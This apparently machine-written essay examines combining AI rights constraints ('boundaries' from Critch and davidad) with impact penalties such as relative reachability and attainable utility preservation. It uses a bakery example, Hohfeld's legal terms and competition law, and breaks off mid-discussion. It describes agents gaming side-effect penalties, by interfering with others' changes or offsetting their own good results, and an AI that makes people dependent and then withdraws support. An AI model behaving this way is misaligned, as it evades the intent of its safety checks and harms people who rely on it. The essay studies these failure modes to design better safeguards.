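# Combining rights constraints with impact penalties to limit lawful devaluation by AI

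## What can an AI do to people without violating their rights?

A rights constraint prevents an AI system from choosing any action that would violate someone's right. An impact penalty reduces the system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes what it or anyone else can later achieve. Both aim to keep a capable system from doing damage while it pursues its task. Combining them is worth considering because people can lose a great deal without anyone wronging them. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, and there seems to be no established literature on using them together, so an argument about the combination has to draw on work in law, moral philosophy and machine learning.

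Suppose a woman has run a bakery on the same street for many years. An AI system, acting for an owner who wants to sell bread, leases the empty shop next door. It has the required permits, pays its suppliers, and describes its ingredients truthfully. Its bread is about as good as hers and costs less, and it rarely runs out because it forecasts demand well. Before long, most of her customers buy next door. Nobody has damaged her ovens or interfered with her lease, but her business would now sell for a small part of its former price, and her skill at running it earns her less.

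Her loss is a case of lawful devaluation, which is a fall in the value of someone's assets, skills or business caused by acts that violate no right. If the AI had broken her windows or spread a lie about her kitchen, she might have lost just as much, but a rights constraint would have blocked those acts because they would have wronged her. A translator whose clients move to a cheaper machine service also suffers lawful devaluation.

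### Safety as respect for boundaries

The AI next door has behaved very well by the standard of one line of safety research, which is based on the concept of a boundary. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch began a series of posts arguing that theories of rational agents lack this concept. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. Its examples include cell membranes, skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. A later post, *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. This is attractive to an engineer because an AI built to satisfy preferences must first work out what people want, which it can only infer from their behaviour. Critch argues that a boundary can be identified from the flow of information between systems, which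 different observers can often measure and agree on.

In *Reframing inner alignment* (2022), David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed boundaries as a core safety property for model checking. Model checking is a family of methods that prove whether a system can ever do a specified thing within a mathematical model of the world. An AI whose behaviour passed the check would at least not kill people.

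The aim was deliberately modest. Chris Lakin, who wrote several posts on the idea and prefers the word "membranes", explains in *Safety first* (2024) that davidad was betting on a shortcut, the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". It holds that there is a list of features, understandable to humans, such that keeping violations of each one close to zero makes humanity's survival highly likely. Lakin passes on the analogy that a person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that her ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Lakin (2024) calls the result "bare minimum safety". A person whose membrane holds stays alive and keeps control over what lies inside it, but this doesn't guarantee that things go well for her outside it, and a baker's customers are outside the baker's membrane.

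These posts date from 2022 to 2024, and davidad's work has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds the programme he used to direct, announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), and its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the focus as mathematical tools and cybersecurity. In 2026 he described turning from formal verification towards moral realism in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His earlier idea is still the most developed attempt in these discussions to write down a rights constraint that a machine could obey, and anyone who takes it up can learn from its gaps.

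Critch thought that respecting boundaries might serve as an impact penalty. In Critch's account, an AI does "too much" when it violates the boundary of an existing living or life-supporting system, for example by encroaching on someone's privacy or by moving money from one company to another without permission from the relevant stakeholders. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes a plan in which Critch holds that attempts at "minimizing side effects" can often take the more specific form of respecting boundaries. The bakery is an exception. The baker loses income because her former customers now spend their own money next door, but no money leaves her account without her permission.

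The same problem affects Critch's first use for boundaries, which was in bargaining theory. What two parties agree on depends on their "disagreement point", which is what each of them gets if the talks fail. Critch points out that this fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, and he suggests that boundaries do so because each party can break off talks and return to her own affairs. But if the owner of the new bakery offers to buy the old one, the price the old bakery's owner can hold out for depends on what her shop earns without a deal. The new bakery has already greatly reduced those earnings without crossing her boundary.

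### A claim to the shop and no claim to the customers

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld developed terms that describe exactly what the baker has and what she lacks. He complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations. Hohfeld (1919), in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, sorted these into pairs of terms that describe the same relation from each party's side. One pair is claim and duty. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off. Another pair is privilege and no-right. X has a privilege to walk on his own land, which means he has no duty to Y to stay off it. Y has a no-right, which means he has no claim that X stay off.

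A privilege to do something does not include a claim against interference. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to leave him alone while he tries. X violates no right of theirs if he eats the salad, and an owner violates no right of his by gripping the dish so firmly that he gets nothing.

Hohfeld used the distinction to criticize a famous judgment on trade, *Quinn v. Leathem*. Lord Lindley had reasoned that because a man is at liberty to deal with anyone willing to deal with him, everybody else has a general duty not to prevent it. Hohfeld called that a non sequitur. The liberty implies only that other people have no claim that the man refrain from trading. Whether he should also have a claim against certain kinds of interference is, Hohfeld wrote, "ultimately a question of justice and policy", and needs a separate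 argument.

For the two bakeries the pairs come out as follows. (The law puts the rival's duties on the owner for whom the AI acts; a rights constraint makes the AI behave as though they were its own.)

| Matter | The established baker has | The rival has |
|---|---|---|
| Her premises, ovens, stock and till | a claim that the rival leave them alone | a duty to leave them alone |
| Her own baking and selling | a privilege of doing it | a no-right that she stop |
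| Where her customers shop tomorrow | a no-right that the rival not court them | a privilege of courting them |

The gap is in the bottom row. A rights constraint removes actions that would breach a duty. Signing a lease, baking a loaf and pricing it breach no duty, so they all stay available, however much the baker loses. A contract would help her a little, since a standing order from a café gives her a claim against the café while the order runs. But such a contract changes only the relation between the people who made it. In Hohfeld's example, the owner of a salad who promises one neighbour never to eat it owes no such duty to anyone else.

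The pairs show only where legal systems draw the line. Explaining why they draw it there, when they could have given her more protection, requires looking at the reasons for permitting competition.

### What readers of the boundary posts objected

Readers noticed the same gap early, mostly using more severe examples than the bakery. In a comment on Lakin's post on formalizing safety, one reader asked which of seven acts would pierce a person's membrane, including destroying all of her food sources without touching her body. "Almost surely not", davidad answered, and he concluded that besides its prohibitions the AI would need a handful of positive goals, such as providing clean water and sustenance and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. Another act on the list was giving someone free food that she would have chosen to buy. He thought this was probably not a violation either, as long as she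 has the usual control over whether to accept it. This is the bakery case with a price of zero, but the question and the answer are both about the person who eats the food and don't mention the person who would have sold it to her.

These answers rest on a technical test. Lakin had suggested modelling a membrane as a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside must pass. The test davidad proposed depends on how well such a simplified model predicts. Suppose a model of a person assumes that the world reaches her only through ordinary channels such as her senses. An action pierces her boundary if, compared with what would have happened otherwise, it makes this model predict worse than a model that allows any influence. A sound violent enough to injure her would do that, but ordinary speech would not. The test should find that the baker's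 boundary was not pierced, though davidad did not discuss such a case. Fewer people come through her door, she notices, and she worries about the rent, all of which the simplified model can account for.

Davidad counts unprecedented stimuli, beyond a person's normal "operating conditions", as boundary violations. A defender of boundaries might argue that an AI competitor qualifies because it is new. But those conditions concern what reaches the person, and the baker faces an empty shop, which bakers have faced before.

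A commenter on a companion post, *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024), pointed out that taking all the food from the local supermarkets would starve a person without crossing that person's boundary, and that blocking out the sun would do the same to humanity. The reply was that blocking out the sun might be a violation, and that taking the food probably wronged the farmer, though not the person who starved.

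A commenter on Lakin's compilation described a slower disaster, in which an AI automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation on their own, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The commenter argued that this would count as respecting boundaries and still be evil. Another participant replied that if the AI had promised its support under an agreement, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. That is a fair answer if there was a promise, but an AI that became indispensable by selling cheaply might never have made one. Under Hohfeld's pairs, A has a privilege of not doing work for B that A has not contracted to do. davidad's verdict on another of the seven acts, withholding a cure from someone who is dying, supports the same conclusion, because he holds that omitting a beneficial action is not a counterfactual impact. An AI could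 therefore put a local baker out of business by competing with him, and later close its own shop and leave the street without bread, with no violation at either stage.

None of this refutes the proposal on its own terms, because davidad agreed in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) that protecting boundaries would not be sufficient for all of safety. His earlier sketch of a "night watchman" AI, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), already went further. The watchman would judge the world by its worst-off citizen, counting both violations of boundaries and shortfalls from a baseline access to natural resources. Counting shortfalls deals with poisoned wells and probably with the sun. It does little for the baker, who can have all the air and water she needs and still go out of business. Her case is closer to the most ambitious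 of three injunctions that davidad hoped boundaries might express, the one against "excluding humans from cooperation". Asked for an example, he suggested using boundaries to identify the humans and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, but he added that he had not thought much about this direction.

### Why adding property does not close the gap

The obvious fix is to extend the boundary to cover what people own. Lakin mentions that it may be possible to formalize and enforce physical property rights in the same way, and someone replied to the question about food sources that extending membranes to property could solve the problem. The questioner answered that the food sources belong to a farmer, so the person who eats the food still has no protection of her own. Another commenter, under the dialogue with davidad, noted that property boundaries vary widely with culture, local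 law and custom. The commenter also saw this as an advantage, since builders could fit an AI to the boundaries that local law already protects. A boundary rule that follows the law in this way is fully a rights constraint.

Suppose the repair succeeds and the AI respects everything the baker owns, including her ovens and recipe book. A buyer of the bakery would also have paid for the expectation that customers would keep coming, which depends on their choices. In Hohfeld's terms, each customer has a privilege of buying bread where he likes, and the baker has a no-right that he buy it from her, meaning she has no claim to his business. Her property gives her claims against people who would enter, take or damage it, but no claim that strangers keep wanting what it produces. It is a short inference from Hohfeld's pairs that property rights protect only the things owned, so they don't protect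 most of the value of a business, which comes from outside those things.

Giving people the missing claim, a right to the value of what they own, would take a privilege away from someone else, because every claim imposes a duty on somebody. If the duty fell on the baker's customers, they would have to keep buying from her. If it fell on her competitors, they would have to stop selling what she sells, sell a worse version, or charge more. Hohfeld observed about another trade dispute that one side has privileges exactly to the extent that the other side has no rights. The new claim would also be mutual. The AI's bakery has a market value too, and the baker lowers it whenever she wins a customer back, so each shop would violate the other's right by staying open.

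A sceptical commenter under Lakin's post had predicted this kind of problem for membranes in general. The commenter argued that under a narrow definition, it is easy to name ways to destroy someone without piercing their membrane, while under a wide one, membranes overlap and everyone constantly has to pierce everyone else's. Another reader reasonably objected that this was a claim about all possible definitions, made without proof. But no general proof is needed to show that membranes overlap if they include market value, since two bakeries on the same street are an example.

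Prices came up only once in that thread, when a commenter argued that membranes are too complex a rule for a machine to follow. The commenter gave the examples of an AI that makes food unaffordable as a distant consequence of its actions, and of a billion AIs that each release a little toxic gas. Nobody discussed the food example further. In that example, people's losses come through a market, so a constraint that checks one action at a time for a rights violation would not find one.

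### A vocabulary for the second safeguard

Work on impact penalties uses the language of sequential decision making, in which an agent acts, the world responds, and the agent acts again. A *state*, written *s*, is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next and how likely it is. On the baker's street, it would include which shops are open, what they charge and where people are used to shopping. An *action*, *a*, is what the agent does in one step, such as setting a price. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one step. During a no-op, bread still goes stale and customers still choose a shop. The effects of earlier actions also remain, such as a lease that the AI signed last year.

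A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action for every state it might meet. A *reward*, *R*, is a number attached to each state that records how good the state is by the standard of some goal. Since a policy produces a whole stream of rewards, one needs a way to add them up, and the usual way gives later rewards less weight. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now; with γ = 0.99, for about nine tenths. The *value function* is the total that a policy can expect to collect from a given starting state:

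$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here *t* is the step number and 𝔼 is the average over all chance outcomes. If the agent uses the best available policy, the result is the optimal value, *V*\*(*s*), which is the most that anyone with this reward and these options could expect from state *s*.

A rights constraint removes actions from the list a policy may choose from, whereas an impact penalty leaves the list unchanged and reduces the reward.

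A value function can be defined for the baker as well as for the AI. If it uses her reward and the actions open to her, *V*\* is the best she can expect from her current position. Lawful devaluation is then, roughly, a fall in her *V*\* that the AI causes using only actions on the shortened list. This definition is approximate because the price her shop would fetch differs from the life she can still make for herself, and the difference will matter. But it expresses her loss as a quantity that a machine could calculate and a penalty could apply to. The open questions are whether such a penalty would capture what happened to her and, if it did, whether the AI could still open a bakery anywhere that already had one.

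## Why do law and ethics let people ruin one another by competing?

Hohfeld's pairs don't explain why the rival has the privilege of courting the baker's customers. In *How to Do Things with Hohfeld*, Schlag (2015) quotes Arthur Corbin, an early admirer of Hohfeld, on where judges may look for reasons instead, such as public policy or business custom. An impact penalty that counted the baker's loss would penalize an AI for something the law deliberately leaves people free to do, so anyone who proposes one has to respect the reasons for that freedom or show that they don't hold for machines.

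### A postulate about costs and benefits

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, gave an example in his 1894 article "Privilege, Malice, and Intent". A man may open a shop in a village that can support only one of its kind, even if he expects and intends to ruin a deserving widow who already keeps one there. The law allows this deliberate harm on the assumption that free competition does society more good than harm.

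Holmes treated the privilege as the result of a weighing that could have come out differently. Singer (1983), in *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld*, quotes another example from the same article, in which someone in authority advises people not to employ a certain doctor. Holmes thought it good that people can advise one another but bad that a man should lose his business, so "a line has to be drawn". Singer finds this conflict throughout liberal law, which protects the value of property against invasion but lets competition decide what the property is worth. Lawyers call a loss like the widow's *damnum absque injuria*, or harm without wrong. In Singer's view, the greatest fault of the classical theories of rights was that they could not accommodate such losses, because they granted people both freedom of action and security from harm.

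A few years earlier, English judges had considered a case of harsher competition than the widow's. A group of shipowners in the China trade formed an association that gave a 5% rebate to shippers who dealt only with its members. When the Mogul company, which the group had excluded, sent ships to load cargo, the association sent more ships and underbid it. Mogul sued. In the Court of Appeal's 1889 decision in *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co*, Lord Justice Bowen listed the means that no trader may use, including fraud, intimidation, obstruction and the intentional violation of someone's rights. He found that the shipowners had used none of these and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition". The House of Lords agreed in December 1891, holding that the agreement gave Mogul no right to sue.

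The association would break British competition law today, so *Mogul* is a poor guide to how far a privilege to compete should reach. The reasoning is more useful, because the judges gave two different explanations of why Mogul lost. Lord Bramwell held that the shipowners had violated no private right, which suggests that they had nothing to justify. Bowen asked whether they had just cause for the damage. The Privy Council followed Bowen's approach in *Attorney-General of the Commonwealth v. Adelaide Steamship Co. Ltd* (1913). It held that nobody may interfere with another's trade without just cause or excuse, but that carrying on one's trade in good faith, purely in one's own interests, can be such an excuse. On this view, harming a competitor requires a justification, and competing normally provides one.

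Mill (1859) does not side with Bramwell, even though *On Liberty* is famous for the principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. In the fifth chapter, he explains that harm is necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort, and Mill thinks it better for mankind in general that people pursue their aims undeterred by this. He concludes that disappointed competitors have no right, "either legal or moral", to be spared such losses, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

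Mill then separates the case for free trade from the case for liberty. Trade is "a social act", so in principle society may control it. He argues that controls on producers are wrong only because they don't achieve their purpose. Goods are cheapest and best, he says, when sellers are free and buyers are equally free to go elsewhere. Mill's case for the new bakery, like Holmes's, therefore depends on facts about how markets work, and those facts can change when a new kind of seller arrives.

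### Swimmers in separate lanes

Other philosophers want a defence that doesn't depend on adding up gains and losses. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, quotes two of them before disagreeing with both. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Ronald Dworkin compares people to swimmers in marked lanes. Each may concentrate on his own race, even if he gets the prize, job or house that another wanted. Dworkin calls the loser's setback "bare competition harm" and argues that nobody could begin to lead a life if it were forbidden. Crossing into someone else's lane is different, because it takes over a decision that belongs to that person, such as what happens to her body. In one of Dworkin's examples, which resembles the bakery case, a supermarket chain picks the town where he keeps a small grocery, and he is harmed only because his shop happens to be there.

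Arthur Ripstein reaches the same conclusion in "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006). If you build a better mousetrap, I may lose customers, but I was never entitled to them, so my sovereignty (my independence within the sphere that is mine to control) is intact. On this view, the size of the loss makes no difference.

Robert Nozick's theory of property is a harder test because it does contain a rule against making other people worse off, called the Lockean proviso after John Locke. In the version Nozick (1974) defends in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, someone who takes an unowned thing gets no full property right in it if people who can no longer use it end up worse off. For example, someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water. The same limit applies to an owner whose water hole becomes the only one because all the others dry up, even though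 that is not his fault.

Nozick explicitly excludes the baker's case from the proviso, which does not cover the way I worsen a seller's position if I take materials, make some of what he sells and compete with him. Whether an appropriation violates the proviso depends on how it affects people. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals, and will sell it only on his own terms, deprives nobody of the chemicals. The AI's flour is just as easy to get. Nozick doesn't argue separately for the exclusion in this passage, but it fits his wider view, since a proviso that protected sellers from competitors would undo most of the property rights it was meant to qualify.

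Stricter libertarians, such as Murray Rothbard and Hans-Hermann Hoppe, hold that property rights protect the physical integrity of things but never their value. They usually argue that I can tell whether I am about to damage your oven, but its value depends on what everyone else wants, so nobody could be sure of fulfilling a duty to preserve that value. People who aren't libertarians can accept part of this. Cornell quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1918 case about whether a news agency owned the news it had gathered. Brandeis thought that a thing was not property merely because it took money and labour to produce and others would pay for it.

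### Cornell's challenge

Cornell accepts that building a better mousetrap wrongs nobody. But *Competition Wrongs* argues in three steps against the conclusion Dworkin and Ripstein draw from this example, that a person is wronged only when someone violates her rights.

Cornell begins with cases in which a competitor clearly has a complaint. Coca-Cola sold a juice with the words "pomegranate blueberry" prominent on the label. It was 99.4% apple and grape juice, with 0.3% pomegranate and 0.2% blueberry. POM Wonderful, which sells real pomegranate juice, sued. The label misled shoppers and didn't mention POM, yet American law lets POM sue in its own right and can measure damages by what POM lost. Cornell argues that the claim really is POM's, against the objection that the law is only using POM to enforce the rules on the public's behalf. When a private person sues over a fraud on the government,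 the damages follow the government's loss, and the government can take over the case. POM, by contrast, controls its own case and recovers for its own injury.

Cornell requires any right that would explain POM's complaint to belong to the injured party in particular, do more than name the wrong, and describe what she has lost. A property right in one's customers would be far too strong, since it would let POM object to an honest seller of pomegranate juice. A right that one's competitors obey the rules does not fit the cases either. The Supreme Court let Static Control sue the printer maker Lexmark over misleading statements to printer users, although Static Control did not compete with Lexmark and only supplied parts to firms that did. That right would also give a business a grievance when a rival's illegal scheme hurt nobody but the rival. Everyone who keeps the market's rules would have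 an equal right that others who benefit from them do the same, so that right would not belong to the injured party in particular. Ben & Jerry's obeys antitrust law, but that hardly gives it a personal claim that Microsoft obey it too.

After finding no right that works, Cornell asks why competitors normally don't have to answer to each other for the harm they cause. He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which two boxers may each try to win without any concern for the other, because there are good reasons for holding the match and it would be pointless if they helped each other. Market competitors have a similar licence because competition serves the public. A trader who acts against that purpose loses the licence and has to answer for the harm. A competition wrong is therefore a loss caused by conduct "inconsistent with the broader social value of the competition".

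The search for a right is the weakest step in Cornell's argument, and he partly concedes this when he grants that negative arguments always seem incomplete. He dismisses a right not to be *harmed* by a competitor's rule-breaking as a placeholder, because it depends on the outcome and marks out no sphere of control in advance. A defender of rights could answer that the familiar right not to be injured by carelessness also depends on the outcome. Cornell's account may also allow too many complaints. If POM may complain, it is unclear why the dry cleaner whose customers worked at POM may not. Cornell would limit such suits by asking what actually caused the loss, or on practical grounds, but he admits that causation is notoriously hard to establish.

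The dispute makes no difference to the baker's case at first. The AI sells its bread honestly and cheaply, which is what competition is for, so Cornell would agree with Dworkin that nobody has wronged her. The dispute also does little damage to a rights constraint. A constraint that blocks violations of anyone's rights would stop the misleading label for the shoppers' sake, and POM would benefit. The disagreement is about whether harm to a competitor needs a justification. For Dworkin and Ripstein it doesn't, so penalizing it is a mistake from the outset. For Cornell, and under the Privy Council's "just cause", it does, and competition usually supplies one. A penalty with an exemption for valuable competition would have roughly that structure. The exemption would lapse wherever competition stopped serving the public, whether or not anyone had broken a rule.

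### When the loss is only a transfer

Economists explain the public's gain more exactly by distinguishing a *pecuniary externality*, an effect on other people that works only through prices, from a *technological* one, such as smoke, which uses up or damages something real. Cornell quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner on a petrol station that opens opposite another and draws away its revenue. The new station gains what the old one loses, so society is no poorer. If the new station's owner had destroyed the old station's pumps, society would have had fewer pumps.

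Suppose the baker sells 200 loaves a day at £4 and each costs her £2 to make. A rival with the same costs takes all her customers by charging £3. She loses £400 a day, the customers save £200 and the rival earns £200, so the total is unchanged. Now suppose the rival is an AI that also charges £3 but bakes each loaf for £1. The baker still loses £400 and the customers still save £200, but the AI's owner earns £400. Together they are £200 better off because the loaves cost £200 less to make.

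The gain depends on an assumption about the baker's costs. If half of her £2 was wages for an assistant, the saving is real only if the assistant does something equally useful elsewhere. If he stays at home, and gets nothing from the free time, he loses £200 a day and the total gain is zero. (The cost of fitting out a second shop would then turn it into a loss.)

The general argument can be written in one line. Let the price of bread change by a small amount Δ*p*. Write *z*ᵢ for the amount that person *i* sells minus the amount she buys, λᵢ for what an extra pound is worth to her, and *w*ᵢ for the weight that her welfare gets in the total. The change in total welfare is then approximately

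$$\Delta W = \Delta p \sum_i w_i \lambda_i z_i$$

Every loaf sold is also bought, so the *z*ᵢ add up to zero. If *w*ᵢλᵢ is the same for everybody, the whole sum is zero, and the price change only transfers money between people. Choosing the weights to make this true means counting a pound equally whoever holds it. That is a moral decision, because a pound may matter more to a struggling baker than to her customers.

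Complete markets allow one set of weights to work in every eventuality, because people can insure in advance against anything that might happen, including a better bakery opening next door. At the going price, the baker would buy insurance until a pound if the rival opens, relative to a pound if it doesn't, was worth the same to her as to everyone else. In reality nobody sells her that insurance, so a pound becomes much more valuable to her when the rival opens, while its value to her customers changes little. No single set of weights then makes the sum zero both with and without the rival, and the fall in price has a real effect on welfare.

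Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in "Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets" (1986) that pecuniary externalities generally do matter for efficiency when some markets are missing or people know different things. Taxes or subsidies could then usually make some people better off and nobody worse off. When information is imperfect, prices affect efficiency by changing who trades and how they behave. Suppose a bank cannot tell a badly run bakery from a good one with an unbeatable competitor next door. After a wave of failures, it might charge every baker more for a loan, including those with no rival nearby.

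The theorem doesn't show that there is too much competition, since the right correction might be a subsidy for the entrant. It also applies to nearly every real market, including the widow's village. If missing insurance were enough to make competing wrong, human shopkeepers would be doing wrong too. Because the theorem applies so widely, the economists' argument cannot justify the privilege to compete by showing that the losses are harmless. Defending the privilege in real markets still requires Holmes's postulate that the gains exceed the losses on the whole.

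### Which reasons carry over to an AI

These writers were thinking of human traders and their firms, so applying their reasons to an AI competitor is an inference. Some of the reasons apply unchanged. The baker isn't entitled to her customers because they are free to shop where they like, and they are just as free when the shop next door belongs to a machine's owner. The distinction between a thing and its value also applies whoever the competitor is. Nozick's exclusion applies too, provided that others can easily get the AI's materials.

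But these reasons show only that the baker has no *claim* that the AI hold back. The AI's privilege to compete does not oblige it to do so. An owner who instructs an AI never to open beside an existing bakery wrongs no one, and neither does a designer who builds in a penalty with a similar effect. An impact penalty is therefore compatible with what Ripstein and Nozick say about the loser's lack of entitlement.

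The good that competition does counts against the penalty. Mill's argument from cheapness and quality applies to an AI at least as strongly as to a human baker, because each sale the penalty prevents would have given somebody bread they preferred. But the argument holds only if buyers can go elsewhere. A human baker who drives out the last competitor and raises prices has to worry that someone else will open a bakery. An AI that could match any newcomer's prices within minutes might discourage that person from opening one, and buyers' freedom to go elsewhere would then be worth much less.

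Dworkin's argument that nobody could lead a life without the freedom to compete applies only partly to the penalty, because the penalty restricts a tool, and the tool's owner can still open a bakery and run it herself. The restriction matters more to someone with few skills and little capital, for whom the AI may be the only way into the trade, than to a large company.

The reasons based on total benefits and losses are the most vulnerable to a change in speed and scale. Holmes's newcomer ruins one widow in one village, and it takes him years of work. She can see her customers leaving, and her children can learn another trade. If the same AI system can open in every village in the same month, the benefits may be larger than anything Holmes had in mind, but the losses may be too, and people have less time to find other work. An insurer would also struggle to cover bakers against an event that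 hits all of them at once. The postulate might still hold, but experience with human shopkeepers is not good evidence that it does.

Lord Bramwell made a similar point in *Mogul*. He explained that an act can be lawful when one person does it but unlawful when several do it together, because a man may be able to face a single opponent and yet not be "fairly matched against several". The law treats an AI running as a thousand copies for one owner as a single competitor, even though in practice it is closer to several.

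Nozick's confidence in markets has a comparable weak point. He expected that nobody would buy up the whole supply of something vital, because each purchase makes the rest more expensive. He imagined an exception in which a buyer secretly bids to all the owners at the same time, and each sells believing that the others still have plenty. This would be hard for a person to organise but much easier for software that can negotiate with everyone at once.

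## What do relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure?

A penalty that counts the baker's loss needs a formula, and much of the later work builds on two. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018, and Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. Both groups were concerned with side effects rather than markets. A side effect here is damage that a system does because its designers never told it not to. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its way, and no designer can list everything that might be in the way.

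A flat prohibition is a poor remedy, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain. A rule against ever making the starting situation unreachable would save the vase. It would also stop a cooking robot from making an omelette, however much its owner wanted one, because nobody can put a broken egg back together. With a penalty, the size of the reward can decide. The robot gains only a second or two by breaking the vase, so the penalty outweighs the gain, but the reward for the omelette is large enough to pay for the eggs. At each step *t* the agent receives

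$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state that the penalty compares it with. The deviation measure *d* measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how heavily that difference counts against the task reward. The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and a bad choice of either can produce behaviour worse than the side effects the penalty was meant to prevent.

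### Compared with what?

The most obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated room divided into squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by walking to a goal square, which it can reach just as fast without touching the belt. Once the person has eaten, states that contain the sushi can no longer be reached. A penalty that compares the present with the starting state penalizes the agent for this loss, and the agent can avoid that by taking the sushi off the belt. This fault is called *interference*: the agent stops changes that other people or natural processes would have made. On the baker's street, an AI with this baseline could have a reason to stop her from retiring or a human newcomer from opening across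 the road.

The *inaction* baseline avoids this fault by comparing the present with the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the agent receives no penalty for it. But this baseline causes a different problem in a second gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the imagined world, so an agent that saves it is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. The agent does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. This behavior is called *offsetting*, because the agent undoes its own good result to return to the baseline.

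Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced a third baseline in *Conservative Agency* to prevent this. It is called *stepwise inaction*, and it compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and the baseline includes the intact vase from then on.

Comparing only one step ahead would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The usual fix is to simulate two futures, one after the action and one after the no-op, with the agent idle from then on, and compare them over the following steps. This requires a model of how the world works.

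Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure with a simple learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes. For each penalty they chose the weight β that gave the best average result, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the failures. They averaged over 20 runs and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the faulty one. In the sushi room, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding either relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0, while both inaction baselines raised it close to 1. In the vase room, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, but every measure did well with the stepwise inaction baseline.

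The stepwise baseline also has a flaw, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shops, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the simulated futures include the breakage. From then on, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The 2020 paper therefore returns to comparing with inaction from the start. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only the first is desirable. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both,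 while the inaction baseline allows both.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a driver does nothing on a motorway, the car will probably crash, and an agent that compares the results of its driving with that crash has no reason to avoid spilling the coffee.

### What the agent can still reach

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It fails because it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break one vase therefore has no incentive under this measure to protect the others.

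Relative reachability looks at every state the agent might want to get to. For any two states *x* and *y*, the reachability of *y* from *x* is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;\,y)}\right]$$

*N* is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γᵣ is a discount factor for delay. A state that the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1 delay doesn't matter, and *R* is simply the probability of ever arriving. The "max" means that the formula uses whichever policy is best for getting to *y*. The penalty then averages the losses over the set 𝒮 of all states. With *c* for the current state and *b* for the baseline, it is

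$$d_{RR}(c; b) = \frac{\sum_{s} \max\{0,\ R(b; s) - R(c; s)\}}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

For each state *s*, the formula takes the reachability of *s* from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the present state. It then averages these differences across states, counting a difference as zero if *s* is easier to reach from the present state than from the baseline.

An example in the 2018 paper has two vases, which gives four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the state where both are whole. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state where both are whole or the state where only the second is broken, so the penalty without discounting is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, and the penalty is 3/4. The simpler measure would give a penalty of 1 in either case.

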